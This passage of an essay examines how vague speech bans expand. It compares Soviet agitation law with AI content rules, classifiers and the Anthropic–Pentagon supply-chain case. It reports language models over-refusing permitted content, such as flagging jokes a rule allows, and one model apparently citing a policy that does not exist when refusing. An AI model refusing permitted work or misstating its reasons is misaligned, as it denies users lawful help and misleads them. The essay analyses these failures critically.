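Precise wording may not do much to stop a ban from expanding either. Soviet judges convicted people who had called for nothing, although the clause required a call. AI models can also ignore a rule's limits. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models three rules to apply to the same texts. The rules covered offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and usable instructions for doing harm. The rule on wording allowed mild, joking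 or quoted expressions unless they were severe, repeated or dominant.

When the models applied the wording rule to a set of social-media comments, their verdicts matched the expected ones only 57–63% of the time, mostly because they flagged comments the rule allowed. Under the rule on intent, they tended to miss violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only a quarter of them. These percentages are approximate because the expected verdicts came from a formula applied to another model's scores. Still, a model may keep blocking jokes even after a drafter adds an exception for them.

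### Who pays for which mistake

A little algebra makes the second premise clearer. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that a speaker is guilty. Letting a guilty person go costs the official *M*, and punishing an innocent one costs him *W*. Punishing is the safer choice for him whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If acting against an innocent person and missing a violation are equally bad for an enforcer, he acts when guilt is more likely than not. If missing a violation is 99 times as bad for him, he acts when the chance of guilt is above 1%. He can do this without being cruel or misunderstanding the law.

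Soviet judges in 1935 and 1936 were close to the second situation, since an acquittal put their careers at risk and a wrongful conviction usually did not. The Take It Down Act's removal duty and China's penalties for forbidden answers create milder versions of the same imbalance.

An obvious objection is that AI companies can lose customers by refusing requests needlessly, so *W* is well above zero. Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards after users complained, whereas a Soviet farmer could not choose a different regional court. For ordinary commercial products, this objection probably defeats the premise. It is weaker when few paying customers want the blocked material, as with limericks about foreign kings, and when a company fears a regulator or a catastrophe more than lost sales.

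Models can over-flag content even without a penalty for misses. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three small open models on a set of Wikipedia comments, about 11% of them toxic. The prompt told the models to answer "no" if unsure, but they still flagged between 22% and 37% of the sentences. The experiment did not penalise misses, so the tendency must have come from something else, perhaps the models' training.

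### Getting a mistake corrected

The third premise is too strong even for the Soviet Union, where higher courts overturned some agitation verdicts. In India the legal correction was complete but took years to reach police stations. In California it came in about two weeks.

Users usually cannot appeal a chatbot's refusal, but they can rephrase the question, ask a competitor's model, or run an open-weight model themselves. Losing an account is more serious, especially for someone whose business depends on it.

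A user who is wrongly refused by one company can get his answer from a rival, but the first company may never learn of its mistake. It is much more likely to learn of a missed violation, through a news story, a complaint or a researcher's report. Being able to go elsewhere easily therefore protects users, but it also deprives the company of some of the evidence it needs to narrow its rules.

### From a wide ban to a growing one

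If all three premises hold, enforcers will read a ban widely, but it does not follow that the ban will grow. An official who acts on a 1% suspicion on his first day will do the same on his thousandth if nothing else changes.

These incentives widen the category only if missing a violation becomes worse for the enforcer relative to wrongly flagging something. That happened to Soviet judges after Kirov's murder, and to Anthropic when the US government put export controls on Fable 5. The balance can also shift the other way, as it did when users complained. A prediction of steady growth therefore needs to explain why the pressure to widen the category would continue.

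In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will make a decision you oppose. He describes many ways this can happen and stresses that none of them works automatically.

One mechanism is a fall in costs. Suppose 20% of voters want no street cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Suppose also that 30% of each pro-camera group think cameras are too expensive. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails, but a proposal for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. Once the cameras are up, their price no longer matters, and face recognition passes with 60% even though no voter has changed his mind about surveillance.

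A safeguard classifier resembles the cameras. To stop biological weapons, a company may build a system that scores every message. Blocking another category then mostly takes new examples and another round of training. The company's views on that category may not have changed, but acting on them now takes less work.

Volokh also describes a slippery slope driven by people's dislike of unequal treatment. A model that refuses jokes about one religion but writes them about another invites demands that it treat both alike. That pressure could widen the ban or abolish it, and Volokh accepts that such slopes can lead to more freedom as well as less. He adds that a precedent with a vague justification can later support a broader decision.

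Most of Volokh's examples involve new laws or court rulings, so they explain textual expansion best. *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes a health official in Princeton who said in 1993 that a rule about minors' access to cigarette machines was not a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. Her commission later openly banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns, though the sequence alone does not prove that the first rule caused the second. Volokh says he did not focus closely on administrative or executive decisions, which are the nearest equivalent to decisions by a company's policy staff.

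Article 58 is a poor example of a slippery slope in his sense. He warns that other people may go further than the supporters of the first step wanted, but Lenin asked for a broad law from the start.

The psychologist Nick Haslam described a slower process in *Concept Creep* (2016). He argued that over several decades psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, had spread downwards to milder cases and outwards to new kinds of case. Bullying, for example, came to include less severe or unrepeated acts, as well as messages sent online. Haslam attributed the change mainly to a growing sensitivity to harm.

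If Haslam is right, a policy against "harmful" content could widen without anyone deciding to widen it. The people who label training examples would apply the word as it is currently used, and models would learn that usage. This is a plausible way for a rule's interpretation to expand, but Haslam studied psychologists' vocabulary, not how rules are enforced. His account also fits Article 58 badly, since Soviet enforcement swung within months as the leadership's campaigns changed.

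### Blue dots and unethical experiments

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people expand a category simply because its members become rare. Its seven experiments each had between 21 and 91 Harvard students. In the first, students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and decided whether each one was blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mixture did not change their judgments in this way.

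Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift. Neither did telling them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent, though students who got the offer shifted less. When blue dots became more common instead, students counted fewer shades as blue.

The last experiment most closely resembles rule enforcement. Eighty-four students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous proposal, people would be given a plant that causes itching and told it was a remedy for itching.

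This is good evidence that a category can widen without new wording and without any penalty for leniency. A moderator whose system has driven away the worst users might come to see ordinary rudeness as abuse. But the effect depends heavily on whether people learn about their mistakes. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online and analysed 51 people. Each person did the task both with and without being told after every answer whether it was right. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people widened the category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback.

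A second experiment, with bumpy and rounded shapes, gave a similar result. In that experiment, people who had already done the task with feedback did not widen the category after the feedback stopped. The third premise therefore matters more than it first appears to, because correction can reverse the drift. But Lyu and colleagues told participants about both kinds of mistake, and a company that hears mainly about missed violations gets much less balanced feedback.

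Replications have had mixed results. Two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reproduced the shift with colours. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, failed to reproduce a related finding about women's judgments of body size. It used 201 participants, while the original study used 419. It attributed the failure more to an insensitive design than to a wrong hypothesis, because participants had seen few bodies of the ambiguous sizes.

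If anything, the evidence on AI points the other way. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a neural network far smaller than a language model on a similar task. When one category became rare, the network missed 39% of that category's members and favoured the common category. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests with long lists of sentences, Llama 3 also found a smaller share of the harmful ones when they were rare. Neither experiment followed a working moderation system over time.

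There is also no obvious reason why a classifier that scores each message separately would drift between rounds of training. The people who label the next set of examples are more likely to introduce drift, because they judge many items in a row and may get little feedback.

The effect also does not explain the Soviet case. It changes how people classify borderline items, and a joke about grain deliveries is far from a borderline case of armed uprising.

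### Where the Soviet case differs

The most obvious difference is the penalty. Chelyabinsk farmers got up to ten years for complaining, while a user who asks an AI for a prohibited limerick gets a refusal. This difference matters morally, and it also affects how a vague ban expands. Fear of a labour camp can make people careful about what they say even at home, but a refusal rarely has that effect, and many users try again. Laws on AI content are a partial exception, since some carry prison terms.

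The Soviet state also had a monopoly on criminal law, whereas a biologist today can choose among AI models whose measured refusals of the same harmless work range from almost none to most of it. AI moderation systems also disagree considerably about what counts as hate speech, according to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals*. This makes moderation less predictable, but it also means that one company's broad reading need not bind everyone. Users with the skill and hardware can also run open-weight models themselves.

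Competition protects people less when every provider answers to the same law. It also protects them less when only a few companies offer the most capable models, because a more permissive alternative may not be good enough for a scientist's work.

A third difference is that the NKVD had quotas to fill in 1937 and 1938 and did not need a broad reading of "agitation" to fill them. The deaths of those years are therefore very weak evidence about the danger of vague wording. Only the cases of 1935 and 1936, when investigators still needed a charge that a court would accept, bear directly on AI rules.

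Finally, Lenin wanted the law to be broad and wrote down why. Some drafters of AI rules have wanted them to be narrow. Anthropic loosened its ban on political advocacy after users complained, and the EU's lawmakers wrote several limits into their ban on manipulation. China's rules are closer to the Soviet pattern in this respect, because political control was among their stated aims from the first draft.

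### Where AI could be worse

Soviet police depended on informers and heard only a fraction of what people said, but a safeguard classifier can score every message that passes through a service. If engineers lower its cut-off, the wider ban applies to every user at once, including people who have never attracted anyone's attention.

AI content rules also have no equivalent of the judges who threw out weak agitation cases at some risk to themselves. A classifier applies whatever boundary its training produced. Staff can object while designing it, but at the moment it refuses a request, nobody reviews the case to decide whether the rule has gone too far.

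One model can also serve many products, such as a school's tutoring program, a hospital's search tool and a newspaper's writing assistant. Users may not know which company's rules are restricting them, and switching products will not help if the alternative uses the same model.

But the same centralisation also makes errors much easier to correct. The Soviet directive of April 1936 did not even save the teacher in Gorky. When a company retrains a classifier, the correction can apply to the next request from every user. An AI ban can therefore both widen and contract faster than the Soviet one did. Whether it widens or contracts depends on what the company learns about its errors and how much leaving them uncorrected harms the company.

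### Is the comparison worth making?

The first objection to the comparison is that Article 58 comes to mind because it ended in catastrophe. An example chosen for its outcome cannot show how often vague bans end that way. Rockford's noise ordinance was also loosely worded, but it may have become slightly narrower.

The comparison may also lead reformers to work on the wrong problem, polishing definitions while leaving in place the penalties that make enforcers overreach. It can keep sensible rules from being adopted too. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where a measure that most people consider good fails because enough of them fear what it will lead to. If every restriction on help with biological weapons reminds people of labour camps, they will find it harder to agree on one.

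The comparison is easiest to defend if it is confined to 1935 and 1936. For those years, historians have the text of the law, the case figures and the private letters of the officials in charge. These show that courts stopped applying a limit that was still in the law, and that inspectors blamed judges for acquittals. Outsiders have no comparable record of how AI companies enforce their policies. The Soviet material suggests what they could ask companies for, starting with who gets into trouble for which mistakes.

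A company could use Vyshinsky's review of agitation cases as a rough model by sampling closed accounts or blocked requests and counting how many of those decisions its own staff would not defend.

That defence is persuasive, but it only justifies using the comparison to raise questions about incentives. It does not justify using the comparison to make predictions, or treating a refused answer as comparable to a prison sentence.

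Several conclusions do not depend on Soviet history. English judges disagreed about what was "grossly offensive", which is reason enough to avoid the phrase in a criminal law. Simple arithmetic shows that when misuse is rare, most blocked requests will come from innocent people. One-sided liability gives platforms a reason to remove lawful posts, and the dot experiments suggest that the standards of enforcers who never hear about their errors may shift. The claim that vague bans expand by their nature does depend on Article 58, which supports it poorly, since enforcement of the agitation clause fell as well as rose while its wording stayed the same.

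## Safeguards against expansion

The agitation clause's requirement of a call to action was a safeguard, but Soviet courts convicted people who had made none. A drafter who wants to keep a ban from expanding therefore has to consider who will apply each limit and what will happen to them if they ignore it. Some of the usual safeguards are wording in the ban itself, and others are duties on the people who enforce it. The duties are probably more important, though the evidence for them is thinner.

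### Requiring intent and harm

If a ban requires intent and likely harm, an enforcer must prove both, as well as showing that somebody said a forbidden kind of thing. This mainly blocks interpretive expansion, because an official who wants to punish a joke must argue that the person telling it meant to do harm. The purpose requirement in the Soviet Union's Article 70 seems to have hindered prosecutors enough that the state added an offence without it. But a hostile court can infer almost any state of mind, as the court in Kiev did when it decided that an educated man must have known he was lying.

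Anthropic's 2024 rule against "false or misleading information" on health or science has neither element. A narrower version might read:

> Users may not use the model to produce a false factual claim about health or science if they know it is false or do not care whether it is true, and they intend other people to rely on it in a way likely to cause serious physical or financial harm.

Suppose four people make requests. A novelist wants a speech in which a village healer promises that bleach cures malaria. A scientist wants help with an article arguing that the official advice on salt is wrong. A trader wants an advertisement telling diabetics that his herbal drops replace insulin, though he has never tested them. A student wants a debate speech defending the old theory that bad air causes cholera.

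| Request | Original clause | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Forbidden on a literal reading, because the healer's claim is false | Allowed, because she does not intend readers to rely on it |
| Scientist | Unclear, because someone must decide whether the article is misleading | Allowed even if he is wrong, because he believes it and has looked at the evidence |
| Trader | Forbidden | Forbidden, because he does not care whether it is true and customers may stop taking insulin |
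| Student | Forbidden on a literal reading | Allowed, because she is arguing a side she was given |

The redraft still stops the trader and leaves the other three alone, but it misses several people the original would have caught. A second trader may sincerely believe in his drops, and his customers will be just as ill. A third may advertise a cold remedy by saying that nine in ten customers felt better within a week. That can be true, since most colds clear up anyway, and the redraft covers only false claims. It also misses a campaign of a thousand small falsehoods, none of which is likely to do serious harm by itself.

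The obvious fix is a second clause requiring people who sell health products to have evidence for their claims, whether or not they believe them. Two narrow clauses would cover most of the traders without covering the novelist or the student.

Enforcement is a bigger problem than the wording. The first trader can tell the model that he is writing a novel about a trader, and a safeguard classifier can check only his text. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested often missed violations when a rule depended on the author's intent. A company applying the redraft would have to look at what an account does over time, such as whether it is filling an online shop with advertisements, and some traders would get their advertising copy before anyone noticed. Letting some requests through might be acceptable for false claims about vaccines, but it would not be for instructions on growing a pathogen,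 because the harm doesn't depend on what the first reader intended.

### Closed lists

A closed list prevents enforcers from extending a ban by analogy. If an act is not on the list, they must ask lawmakers to amend it publicly and cannot quietly reinterpret it. Amendments take time, and while the EU was adding nudify apps to its list, people could keep making nudified images unless another law stopped them.

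A closed list does little to limit a ban if its items are vague. After the Soviet Union abolished the analogy principle, which had let courts punish acts the criminal code didn't name, prosecutors had little need for it in speech cases because "weakening" the regime was still a crime. China's numbered list of AI risks also includes several catch-all items.

### When broad wording is the better choice

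Precise rules have gaps. The judge who struck down California's law on election deepfakes suggested a ban limited to false statements about when, where or how to vote. Such a ban would not cover a fake video, released the night before the election, in which a candidate withdraws from the race. People who study a precise rule will also find ways around it. If a policy forbids advertisers to use the word "cure", they will write "supports recovery" instead.

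Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes rules from standards by when the law is given its content. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone drives. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a judge decides much of the content afterwards. Rules therefore take more effort to write, while standards take more effort to obey and apply, because drivers and judges must each work out what "excessive" means.

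Whether to write a detailed rule depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 extra hours to write and saves six minutes per case. It would take 10,000 cases to make up the time spent writing it. An AI company may face that many similar requests in a morning, which favours detailed rules for common subjects such as medical advice or debugging. If a kind of misuse turns up only twice a year, in a different form each time, a detailed rule would never save as much time as it took to write.

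Kaplow also criticised the claim that rules must catch both too much and too little. Drafters can give a rule as many exceptions as they like, so people who make this claim are often comparing a crude rule with a sophisticated standard.

Standards are no longer expensive to enforce, because an AI model can apply one to a message in a second. But users still cannot predict what the model will decide, and its decision may be bad.

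A standard is better than a rule when misuse is rare and varied and a single gap could be disastrous. Help with biological weapons is the clearest example, since an attacker could use a closed list of forbidden pathogens to find the ones the drafters forgot. Standards also suit duties that fall on a few well-informed companies, such as the EU's duty to assess systemic risk, because those companies can ask the regulator what the standard means. They suit the general public much less well. Even where a standard is the right choice, the enforcer can publish examples of its decisions, which over time will give much of the guidance a rule would.

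### Reasons and appeals

An enforcer who must give a reason for each refusal has to connect the refusal to the rule's text, which makes interpretive expansion visible. Giving reasons also reduces anticipatory expansion, because a user who knows which clause blocked her can tell what is still allowed. India's Supreme Court upheld the government's power to block websites partly because officials had to put their reasons in writing.

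An AI model explaining a refusal may cite a policy that does not exist, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. A useful notice would therefore come from the system's own records and name the clause and the classifier that fired. Attackers can use such notices to work out what the system blocks. Naming the clause but withholding the classifier's score would probably give honest users most of the benefit.

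Appeals can keep a mistaken reading of a rule from becoming the normal one, but they work badly when the reviewer depends on the same people as the enforcer. Soviet higher courts, for example, corrected only a small share of the agitation verdicts they reviewed. An AI company could have an outside body review appeals, as Meta does with the Oversight Board.

A small staff could review such appeals. The hypothetical biology service wrongly blocks 10,000 questions a day. If users appealed 2% of those blocks and each appeal took ten minutes to review, the work would take about 33 hours a day, or roughly five people. The harder problem is that most users will not appeal, so a company that learns of its errors only from appeals will still underestimate them.

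### Published figures, changelogs and expiry dates

Regular sampling would fill that gap. Every quarter, a company could draw 1,000 blocked requests at random, have outsiders judge which ones the written rules allow, and publish that share for each clause, along with the number of blocks and successful appeals. If a clause were expanding in practice, its share would rise over time. Publishing these figures would also provide a baseline for judging improvements. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology diversions, for example, is hard to interpret without a starting figure.

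Sampling requires strangers to read private conversations, so the company would have to remove names or ask for consent. Honest figures would also embarrass the first company to publish them while its competitors published nothing, which is a reason for a regulator to require them from every company.

A company could also improve its figures by widening the written rule until its blocks counted as correct. A dated changelog would expose this and takes almost no effort to keep, but it has to be complete, and OpenAI's left out the deletion of its military ban. A changelog of the policy alone also won't show when an engineer lowers a classifier's threshold. The company could record the date and direction of each such change without giving the threshold itself.

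Expiry dates address bans that outlive their reasons by requiring somebody to argue for the ban again, with evidence from the years it applied. The White House guidance on "woke AI" has another year to run, so it is not yet evidence that expiry works. Renewal may become a formality, and a useful ban may lapse because nobody was paying attention. Expiry dates seem best suited to measures adopted in a hurry, such as the extra cyber classifier that Anthropic trained for Fable 5 while its product was off the market.

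### Penalties in both directions

The safeguards so far mostly help people notice expansion. A penalty for over-enforcement changes the incentive to over-enforce. The enforcer who acts on a 1% chance of a violation does so because missing a violation is 99 times as bad for him as a wrongful block. If a regulator penalized wrongful blocks enough that a missed violation was only three times as bad, the enforcer would wait until the chance of a violation exceeded 25%, even if the wording of the ban stayed the same.

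Evidence for this safeguard is suggestive at best. Feedback on both kinds of mistake kept categories from widening in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, but Chinese models still refuse many lawful requests despite China's cap on refusals. Congress could have tested something similar in the Take It Down Act, but it left out copyright law's damages for knowingly false removal requests.

A penalty for wrongly blocking content needs an outsider to decide which blocks were wrong, and it should vary by subject. A high penalty would do little harm for limericks about kings, but for biological weapons it would push companies to take the risks that the ban exists to prevent. A regulator might reasonably exempt such categories from the penalty and rely on verified access for researchers instead.

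### Court review and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The reasons, limits and procedures in a law restrain the government only if somebody can enforce them. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this in 2026, when two courts reviewed the same conduct under two differently worded laws.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that the company was a supply-chain risk, and on 3 March he signed the formal determination. The laws he used define that risk as follows:

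| | Section 3252 (passed in 2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
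| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The older law's stated target is well documented. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Congress worried that a globalised technology industry left the military open to attacks through counterfeit or malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

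Judge Rita Lin held that this law concerns covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She found that Anthropic could not access or alter a model after the Pentagon deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version first. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government. The Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

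Her ruling also shows how officials can make a procedural safeguard ineffective. The law requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed none. Regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the one in the file came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to the company that "we are very close here".

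The government's case rests on reliability in war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank that supported the Pentagon, argues that a vital supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit accepted much of this argument. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and he cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use old models indefinitely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

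That worry is a good reason to choose another supplier, but whether it makes Anthropic a "supply chain risk" depends on what "manipulate" means. The majority relied on a dictionary definition, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and held that the company's motives were irrelevant, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts. (CCIA is a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case.) Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) likewise argues that Congress's statements point to a narrower target than the dictionary does.

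The two results are unusually good evidence that an intent requirement matters. The appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but it upheld the exclusion because the newer law uses the phrase "any person" and, as the majority read it, requires no bad motive. The wording cannot explain the whole difference, because different judges decided the cases and the appeals court was more deferential on national security.

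The Pentagon clearly tried to expand the older law through interpretation, since its own instructions had described the risk far more narrowly. A court stopped that attempt. The newer law is harder to classify. If the majority is right, Congress wrote an overbroad definition in 2018 and Hegseth merely used it, but if Henderson is right, the Pentagon stretched the definition and the court allowed it.

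Under court review, the government also narrowed its position before either judgment. In his post, Hegseth had forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed this. Its lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

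The two courts differed sharply, though, in how strictly they enforced similar procedural safeguards. Lin refused to treat the Pentagon's shortcuts as harmless. The appeals court excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since argued its case to the Pentagon and lost. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a detailed inquiry into milder measures. If courts always accept a hearing held after the decision, officials have little reason to hold one before it.

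Court review was also slow. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, calling the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had given its staff 180 days from early March to remove Claude, and that deadline passed about three weeks before the judgment.

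On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands in the meantime. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. If a supplier drops its own limits on surveillance for that reason, no court record will show it.
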